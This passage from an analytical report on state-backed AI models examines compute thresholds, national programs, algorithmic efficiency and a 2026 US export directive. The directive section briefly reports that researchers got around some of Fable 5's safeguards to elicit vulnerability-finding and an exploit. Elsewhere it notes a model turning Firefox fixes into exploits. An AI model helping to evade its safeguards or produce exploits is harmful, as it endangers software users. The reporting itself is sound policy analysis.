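| India, BharatGen's Param2 | at most 17 billion | 20 trillion | under 2 × 10^24 | under 20% | Tokens assumed |

In 2024 Aramco announced Metabrain, a model with 250 billion parameters trained on seven trillion "data points". Epoch AI used these figures to estimate the model's training compute, so the estimate is unreliable if the data points were not tokens. The best-documented model near the threshold is Apertus, from two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center. Its training compute was a third below the threshold.

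The Indian models are the furthest below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Sarvam's model is backed by the government's IndiaAI Mission, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, but it uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token, which reduces its training compute. Param2 is so small that it would need about 98 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold even if it used all its parameters for every token.

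Britain may be next to try. A consortium of British firms is building an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer and plans to release it in late 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At 40% utilization, training on the whole machine would take about 54 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

### South Korea's divided chips

South Korea's science ministry runs a competition to develop a national model, and four teams reached its second evaluation in August 2026. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) lists their models at 750 billion parameters for LG, 688 billion for SK Telecom, 314 billion for Motif and 250 billion for Upstage. These totals are a poor guide to training compute. LG AI Research's model more than tripled in size between the first and second rounds, from 236 billion parameters to 750 billion. But its active parameters, the ones used to process each token, rose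 only from 23 billion to the 37 billion reported in *K-EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, so each training token took about 1.6 times as much computation.

A shortage of chips also kept the teams below the threshold. *SKT’s A.X K2 Outperforms Chinese Models in Math and Korean* (Yun, 2026) quotes the science minister as saying that the current support of 735 B200s is too little for world-class models. In 100 days, 735 B200s could do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization, or about 3 × 10^24 at the 23% utilization SK Telecom achieved with A.X K2.

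For the next round, the ministry will give each of the three remaining teams about 1,000 B200s, leased for about 40 billion won per team. At 23% utilization, one team would need more than seven months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If South Korea ended the competition and gave all 3,000 chips to a single team, that team could reach the threshold in about 74 days without any additional chips.

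The South Korean program originally aimed for its models to reach 95% of the performance of the world's best. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that this would have required more than 57 points on a widely used index, on which Motif had 47 and the leading American model had 63. The ministry said it was considering concentrating its budget on one developer. An official told Han and Kim that several companies could form a joint venture, or one company could lead. In the meantime, the ministry still planned to hold the third round and cut the field to two.

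The August evaluation also shows that the program doesn't especially reward scale or raw capability. Motif had the highest index score of the four teams, ten points above Upstage, but was eliminated because 49 professional users and 185 members of the public found its model less useful.

Some of these teams may not depend on public support. SK Telecom received government grants but bought the H200s for A.X K1 itself, according to CNAS. It could also easily have paid the roughly $8 million it would cost to rent chips for A.X K2, and LG is richer still. Upstage and Motif are start-ups, so they are much more likely to depend on the ministry. None of the four is known to have crossed 10^25, so this doesn't yet affect the count, but a concentrated project led by SK Telecom or LG would immediately raise the question of whether to count it as state-backed.

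### China's developers and the state

Chinese developers have trained several models above 10^25 FLOP, but none of the developers that have clearly done so is clearly state-owned. In the table, "strict" means the state owns the developer or the developer's training run depended on public support. "Loose" also includes developers with notable subsidies or a small state shareholding.

| Developer and model | FLOP | Tie to the state | Strict | Loose |
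|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Investment from several cities' funds | Borderline | Yes |
| ByteDance, Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | State entity holds 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary, with a board seat | No | Yes |
| Huawei, Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Grants and government contracts | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Probably about 10^25 | Small state-linked stakes in subsidiaries | No | Yes |
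| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Probably about 10^25 | Mainly private investors | No | Unclear |
| China Telecom, TeleChat2-115B | 6.9 × 10^24 | State-owned company | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Intern-S1 | 7 × 10^23, excluding the base model | Government laboratory | Yes | Yes |

The first three estimates are Epoch AI's, from mid-2025. Epoch AI based those for Pangu Ultra and Doubao-pro on parameter counts and the amount of training data. It inferred the figure for GLM-4-Plus from benchmark scores, a method that overestimated the training compute of DeepSeek-v2, another efficient Chinese model, by a factor of 4.6. An error of that size would put GLM-4-Plus below the threshold. Zhipu would still have one model above it, the first GLM-4, which Epoch AI puts at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with more confidence. Zhipu has since disclosed more about its models, and they don't appear to have used more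 compute. GLM-5, from early 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which gives 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP before reinforcement learning.

The timing of Zhipu's public money also weakens the case for calling its early models state-backed. Funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in March 2025, after Zhipu had released GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus. The case would be stronger for a large training run that Zhipu completes now.

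Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has probably crossed 10^25 FLOP but not 10^26. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, used only 32 billion of its one trillion parameters for each token. At the same ratio, Kimi K3 would use about 90 billion and would cross 10^25 after 18.5 trillion training tokens. That is well within the range of large Chinese training sets, such as the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba reported for Qwen3-Max. Crossing 10^26 in pre-training would take 185 trillion tokens. Qwen3-Max would also have crossed 10^25 if it uses more than 46 billion parameters per token, which is plausible for a model with over a trillion.

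No Chinese model in the table has a published estimate above 10^26. ByteDance is the Chinese developer most likely to have exceeded that level since 2025, because it spends the most on computing and discloses little about its newest models.

Under the strict definition, China has no clear state-backed developer above 10^25, or one if Zhipu counts. Under the loose definition, it has three, or four with Alibaba. The strict worldwide total therefore hasn't changed since mid-2025. It consists of Aramco, plus Zhipu if it counts, and neither is above 10^26.

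The strict count of Chinese state-backed actors could rise without anyone training a larger model. Several Chinese cities already issue vouchers that cover part of developers' computing bills, and state-owned telephone companies run some of the largest data centers. If export controls push private developers such as ByteDance or Moonshot into those data centers, their training runs will depend on public chips, and they could count as state-backed under the definition used here. A forecast should therefore report the Chinese developers separately, so that a change in data center ownership isn't mistaken for a jump in the number of governments able to train large models.

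### From a cluster to a training run

A national cluster usually has many purposes, so a large training run has to share the chips with other work. Suppose a ministry owns 10,000 H100s, which could do 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. If universities and companies are entitled to half the chips, 5,000 are left for the training run.

The ministry also wants to use the models it already has. A model with 70 billion active parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP to process one token. If a million public employees each use 50,000 tokens a day, and the chips serving them run at 10% of peak speed, this takes about 800 H100s, leaving 4,200 for training. AI agents that work through long tasks could easily use ten times as many tokens. Serving would then need about 8,000 chips, leaving none for training.

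Without the agents, the team might use half of the remaining 4,200 chips for experiments and the other 2,100 for the final run. At the 21% utilization that SK Telecom achieved with A.X K1, those 2,100 chips would do 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. The ministry started with more than three times the computing power it needed for 10^25 FLOP, but its final run would reach little more than a third of that total. The shares are invented, but none is extreme, and the result is close to the compute that the Emirati, Spanish, Japanese and Korean developers have used to train their models.

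Switzerland had the computer and the team to train a model past 10^25 FLOP, but apparently no particular reason to continue training that long. Its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 GH200s, and the Apertus team used up to 4,096 of them. The 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million chip-hours, or roughly 60 days on all 4,096. Another six weeks on the same chips would have taken it past 10^25 FLOP.

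Data is a harder limit, especially for countries whose languages have little text online. SK Telecom collected about 16.2 trillion candidate tokens for its A.X K2 model and kept 8.2 trillion after filtering and selection, according to the model's public documentation. In the first stage of training, 73% of the text was English and 15% Korean. With 33 billion active parameters, A.X K2 would have needed about 50 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, about three times the unfiltered pool.

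SK Telecom could instead have reached the threshold by using more compute per token. With all 16.2 trillion tokens, the model would have needed about 103 billion active parameters, which would have made it about three times as expensive to run for every user. A government that wants a cheap service for schools and hospitals has good reason to choose fewer active parameters. Designs that make a model affordable to serve also reduce its training compute, which is probably an underrated reason why national models stay below the threshold.

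Staff are scarce as well. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that researchers account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. At that share, a run with $25 million of computing would need another $8–25 million for staff. A ministry can find the money more easily than the people, because few engineers have handled a run of this size and most of them work for companies that pay very well. Hiring may be getting easier, though. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

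### Adapting a model instead

Developers can get around these problems by starting from a model that someone else has already trained. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open-weight model to a national language or field at single-digit millions of dollars. Renting chips for a 10^25 FLOP run costs around $20 million, or about $60 million with experiments. Adaptation also uses much less compute. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the threshold.

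CNAS's figures suggest that adapting an existing model is still more common than training one from scratch, though the figures differ. Its index listed 21 from-scratch projects in June 2026, out of about 63 model projects, or a third. CNAS's August analysis puts the from-scratch share at about 40%. The difference may come from projects that do both. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the index, counts 17 from-scratch projects in the January data, 19 built on an existing model and 4 that combine the two. Another 10 had not disclosed their approach.

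State-backed developers may adapt existing models even when they have a large cluster. The UAE released K2-Think, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a few months after the announcement of Stargate UAE. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM started from Meta's Llama, and China's Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 on another Qwen model. The US government owns a machine large enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run, but in a June 2026 memorandum, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the president told national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models.

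According to CNAS, the number of from-scratch projects has roughly doubled every year, but about two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. A dense model with 70 billion parameters would need 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a smaller one would need more. Most of the growth is therefore in models well below the threshold. If the number of projects doubled again without any change in their size, that might not increase the number of actors above 10^25 FLOP.

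State-backed models don't need to be large to be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. Other governments mostly want better public services, economic growth, models in their own languages, or less exposure to foreign law, none of which requires a particular number of FLOP.

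There is also a free-rider effect, because each government that pays for a good open model makes it a little less necessary for others to train their own. Of the 50 model projects in the January data, 43 had released their weights in some form or promised to.

This could change if companies stop releasing open models. Consensus Drift notes that Meta has declined, for safety reasons, to open its Muse Spark model in its current form, and that Alibaba has signaled a more closed approach to Qwen. Meta's Llama was the most common base for national models, and Qwen had been gaining a new project every quarter. Kimi K3 has eased the problem for now, but it comes from a Chinese company, and in July there were reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

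### The June 2026 directive

The strongest recent argument for training a national model is the export control directive that the US government sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It covered both versions of the company's newest model, which had been released three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

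Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the directive as an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The directive was legally a licensing requirement, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in time, so it switched off both affected models for everyone and kept its other models available.

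The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic has an interest in defending its product, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

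On 26 June the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. The interruption lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

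Allies found they had little influence. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, and reports at the time suggested Washington would refuse the British request, according to Chandler (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*. Politicians in several countries called for domestic models. Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* quotes a German member of the European Parliament who wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Such a pool would count as one actor here, though potentially a large one.

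In India, the proposals included a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The fund was only a proposal, but one year's money spent entirely on H100s would buy 100,000 to 200,000 of them at the prices used earlier. They could perform 3.5 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which would be more than enough to cross the American threshold.

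The June directive cannot explain the growth in from-scratch projects so far, because CNAS's data end in June 2026 and the number had been doubling for years before that. But officials who want a national model can now cite the directive as an example when they try to persuade finance ministries that an ally might one day cut them off.

A government can respond to that example without training a large model. It can sign contracts with a second supplier or keep a copy of a good open-weight model on its own servers, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend both. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, argues for smaller, more efficient models and questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the expense.

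Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal and could deny it in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison supports the idea that one demonstration of control can lead other states to build expensive duplicates. But Galileo took well over a decade to enter service, and Europe had no free alternative to download in the meantime, as states now do with AI models. I expect the directive to add some state-backed training runs by the early 2030s, and a larger number of clusters that only run other people's models.

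### Missing the frontier and still crossing

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. Their main reason is cost. The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and a single run could cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which they treat as the normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3–5 billion. The United States and China also control about 90% of the relevant computing power, and their laboratories have built up experience that other states can't acquire through spending alone.

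The record so far supports Woodward and Rogoyski's argument. Motif's score of 47 against 63 is the best result from South Korea's program, one of the most serious in the world, and CNAS agrees that all the national models trained from scratch lag far behind. Two reasonable objections are that progress could level off, which would let slower countries catch up, and that the Gulf states could pay for a billion-dollar run if they chose to. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the first possibility, and they acknowledge that their cost figures are uncertain and that much of their evidence is recent grey literature.

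The growth in from-scratch projects doesn't contradict this argument, because the frontier moves further above a fixed threshold every year, and a model can cross the threshold without reaching the frontier. A model could use a fortieth of the compute that went into Grok-3 in early 2025 and still cross 10^25 FLOP. If the largest run in 2030 takes 10^28 FLOP, a national model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP will have used 0.2% as much, which is far below the frontier but still twice the EU's present threshold.

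Charts of national compute shares tend to hide threshold crossings by countries other than the United States and China. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models and finds that these two countries account for nearly all of it. This would remain true if ten more countries each trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, because together they would add less than a quarter of Grok-3's training compute.

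Following Woodward and Rogoyski's advice would also put more governments within reach of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They advise states without frontier capability to spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on domestic infrastructure for running models. Enough H100s to reach the threshold in 100 days cost $70–140 million, which is within that range. A government that bought such a cluster only to run open-weight models could later train on it, but would need to interrupt or move its services for a few months.

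## How algorithmic efficiency changes what a threshold catches

A fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP counts training operations, so better training methods don't bring a government any closer to it. They improve the model a developer gets for the same number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency has probably risen severalfold a year, so reaching a given level of performance takes much less training compute than it used to. A capability that once required a run above the threshold may therefore need only a run well below it a few years later, which many more actors can afford.

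Software that raises utilization is an exception because it gets more FLOP from the same chips. But a team that goes from 21% to 40% utilization has roughly doubled its FLOP and is unlikely to double it again.

Models below the EU's upper threshold have already overtaken models above it. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

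| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model with GPT-4's training compute has high-impact capabilities, but it makes no such presumption about Kimi K2.5, which scored 22 points higher with about a quarter of the compute. Kimi K2.5 also matched Grok 4 with 1/86 of the compute, but the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are a fairer comparison. They scored the same, three months apart, and DeepSeek-R1 used about an eighth of the compute.

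Some capabilities of models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold are dangerous. In October 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5's pre-training used 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so GLM-5.3 is also below the threshold if it took about as much compute.

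### The compute needed for a fixed capability

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then

compute needed in year t = starting compute / g^t.

Matching the performance of a 10^26 FLOP run took about 29,000 H100s for 100 days in 2025. By 2030, it would take much less compute.

| Yearly gain (g) | Time for the compute needed to halve | Compute needed in 2030 | H100s for 100 days | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
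|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 14 months | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,500 | 3.9 years |
| 3 | 8 months | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 120 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 | 5 months | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 7 | 1.4 years |

Even at the slowest rate, the run would need well under half the chips that India has allotted to Sarvam. At the middle rate, a university department could manage it. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments that want to restrain dangerous models would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and the dangerous runs would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor or, in the extreme case, on one consumer chip.

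The formula assumes that g stays constant and that a small run benefits from new methods as much as a large one. Research from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on both assumptions.

### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

Most forecasts start from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho, the study's lead author, concluded in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that efficiency had improved faster in language models than in other kinds of software, but had contributed less to AI progress than the growth in compute.

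Ho has since become less sure of the number. The study treated every laboratory as equally good at any given date, which is clearly false, and a critic has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho discusses this objection but still gives a higher best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. The new figure includes improvements in post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

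One reason for the higher guess is a method that measures capability across many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. Models in the same Llama family share their methods and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

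The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give gains of about 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their full range is 1 to 50. They also had too little data to test whether the gain is the same at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25, so they assumed it is.

A simpler method finds the least training compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability, and measures how fast that minimum falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure this way. The trend line for each level is fitted to only a few models, which can produce absurd slopes. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, so a line through those two models implies that efficiency improves 244-million-fold a year.

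As another check, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running open models of a given quality fell by a factor of about 3 a year, after adjusting for falling hardware prices. This measures the efficiency of running models, not of training them.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments avoid some of these statistical problems. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual savings predicted a combined gain of 21.7-fold over the older baseline design, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

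They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains grew with scale. Most did not. The large exception was replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer was 7.9 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. A later change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data also saved more in larger runs.

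The combined gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, when extrapolated to a typical large run of 2023 (about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP). The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the combined gain may be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, slower than hardware improved over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mainly helped developers with a lot of compute. Their LSTM experiments stayed below about 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change the result considerably.

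This finding matters less for national programs than for students and hobbyists, the small developers who missed out on the full benefit of the Transformer. The state-backed models listed earlier used between 7 × 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, far above the 2023 reference point, so their developers have had that benefit. A program at 10^24 FLOP would lose ground only if the next important method worked best at 10^27. That is possible, but small experiments cannot establish it in advance.

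Scale dependence makes the lower rows of the 2030 table less reliable. If part of the gain disappears in small runs, a developer can't necessarily replace a 10^26 FLOP run with a 2 × 10^22 FLOP run. Past rates are also weak evidence of how much efficiency will improve over current models. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of growing Transformers can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency against an LSTM while gaining nothing against an ordinary Transformer, because the runs get larger but the method stays the same.

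Data may account for more of the progress than algorithms do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the public training recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold, but together they improved it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Small models benefit most from careful filtering because they can't absorb much text, so the gain from newer data might shrink in larger runs, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from the Transformer grows.

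The text collections are free to download, which helps latecomers. But the tests were in English, and much of the gain came from discarding poor text. A government working in a language with little text online can't discard as much, so it may gain less.

| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Compute in 2030 to match a 10^26 run of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, pre-training only | 1.6 | 10^25 FLOP |
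| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ho, 2024 study | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | 3 | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6 | 10^22 FLOP |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10 | 10^21 FLOP |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 60 | 10^17 FLOP |

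The last row is not believable as a five-year forecast, because one H100 can do 10^17 FLOP in about four minutes. But a similar rate may describe a year or two of catching up well, since followers know what works and can train on the leaders' outputs. Over five to ten years, a gain of about 3 is a reasonable middle value, and the real uncertainty is wider than the range of 1.8 to 5.3.

### Wider access and a lasting lead

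*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps the largest developers as well.

In their example, a leading developer, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the leader gains X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the leader has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can reach. If X is dangerous, the leader is therefore likely to discover it first, and the world has until the company catches up to prepare.

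The leaders' budgets have grown fastest, which widens their lead, whereas the simplest version holds all three budgets constant. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency also triples each year, the leaders' effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows 15-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of their compute would trail by about ten months if its compute and efficiency grew as fast as theirs. A government that did a training run of the same size every year, using the latest methods, would need about two and a half years to match each year of progress at the frontier.

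The measured lags are mostly shorter than ten months. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months in an earlier comparison and by four months in the first part of 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports two estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities: six to seven months from Epoch AI, and four to seven from the British government's AI institute. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

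Public benchmarks probably understate how far followers lag, because followers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with private questions. The second figure is close to what the calculation predicts for a developer with a tenth of the compute. The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new approach, such as reasoning, and the others close the gap once they work out how to copy it.

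A model that is only a few months behind can also perform much worse on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser engine. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

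The evidence so far supports both effects, since capabilities spread within months and the leaders stay ahead. Most state-backed developers are further behind than these lags suggest, because private Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. South Korea's national models, for example, remain well behind the leading American model, even though their developers could study everything the open labs had published.

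The main difference from the simple example is that the company with a moderate budget can download a model with capability X instead of waiting until it can afford to train one. Pilz and colleagues discuss this possibility, and downloading has since become how governments normally get such models. A state can therefore gain a capability without appearing in any count of training runs.

### Training on another model's outputs

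Distillation lets a developer reach a capability with less compute than training from scratch would need, even with the best current methods. The saving can be very large on a narrow task. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. Across a broad range of tasks, Epoch AI estimates with low confidence that the saving is severalfold, which would narrow but not close a tenfold gap in compute.

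Developers can distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. The table compares the results for models built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which give an idea of how much of R1's capability the smaller models keep.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
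| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Training the 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's upper threshold. That figure excludes the compute used to train Qwen and R1, which the developer does not have to count, so the declared compute is almost useless for judging what the model can do.

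A government can't rely on distillation alone. A distilled model rarely surpasses the model it learns from in every area, and small distilled models are considerably weaker. Companies can also restrict access to their strongest models, as several did in 2026. Reasoning across many kinds of task seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning, so a national team would still have to do that training itself.

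### More computation at run time

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer, for example by having it write out a long chain of reasoning or make many attempts and keep the best. None of this adds to its training compute, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that existing compute thresholds attach no duties to this extra computation. On some benchmarks, the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute, but they cost much more to run.

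That cost depends on how many answers the user needs. If a national model with 33 billion active parameters makes 100 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time, it uses 6.6 × 10^16 FLOP, at about two FLOP per active parameter per token. An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed would need 11 minutes, which costs about 50 cents at the late-November rental price. A security service with 300 important problems a day could do this on three chips, while a ministry answering a million questions a day this way would need about 7,700.

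Extra computation at run time is therefore most useful for the small number of difficult and possibly dangerous tasks that thresholds are mainly meant to address. Its benefits are limited because each further improvement usually takes several times as many tokens, and because making many attempts helps little if nobody can tell which one is right. Software exploits, however, are easy to check by running them.

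Developers have also shifted training compute toward post-training. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. More training compute no longer reliably means a more capable model, even at the same company.

### Whether cheaper capability means fewer large runs

Algorithmic efficiency can change whether a government wants to use enough compute to cross a threshold, even though the threshold stays at the same number of FLOP. The effect depends on the government's goal. If a goal would have needed a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and efficiency improves threefold a year, the same goal would need about a third as much compute in 2026.

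| Aim | Run needed in 2030 | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The same capability as in 2025 | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | No |
| The best model for the same budget, with chips 30% more cost-effective each year | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| The same distance from the frontier, if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | Yes, if it can afford the run |

A government that wants translation, document search or a reliable assistant for its civil servants belongs in the first row. Once a model does such work well, a better one adds little, and Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up wherever performance has a ceiling. Companies already settle for models that are good enough. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*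 (2026) explains that most corporate work doesn't require the smartest model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, so a government that can wait that long has little reason to train its own.

The second row applies to a government that had dismissed a national model as pointless. By 2028, a 10^25 FLOP training run should perform like a 2025 run of about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost more than $500 million in rented chips at the prices used earlier. In 2028, the same performance would cost around $20 million, before experiments and staff. This could make a national model useful, rather than just prestigious, to a government that refuses to depend on foreign models. The model would still be behind the free alternatives, so the reasons to build it would be control, secrecy or language more than quality.

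South Korea's original goal of reaching 95% of the world's best performance belongs in the third row, as does any military program that has to beat an opponent's model. Efficiency doesn't let these governments use less compute, because their rivals benefit from it too. These few governments are the most likely to keep increasing their training compute. More governments just want a useful model, and among them efficiency probably reduces the number of training runs above 10^25 FLOP and increases the number of capable models below it.

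## Published forecasts of how many models will pass the thresholds

Kumar and Manning published a forecast in April 2025 of how many models will cross the thresholds, and Epoch AI published another in May. Their figures for late 2026 can now be compared with what is known about the models released since, but developers disclose too little to test the forecasts properly.

### Dividing up the world's AI compute

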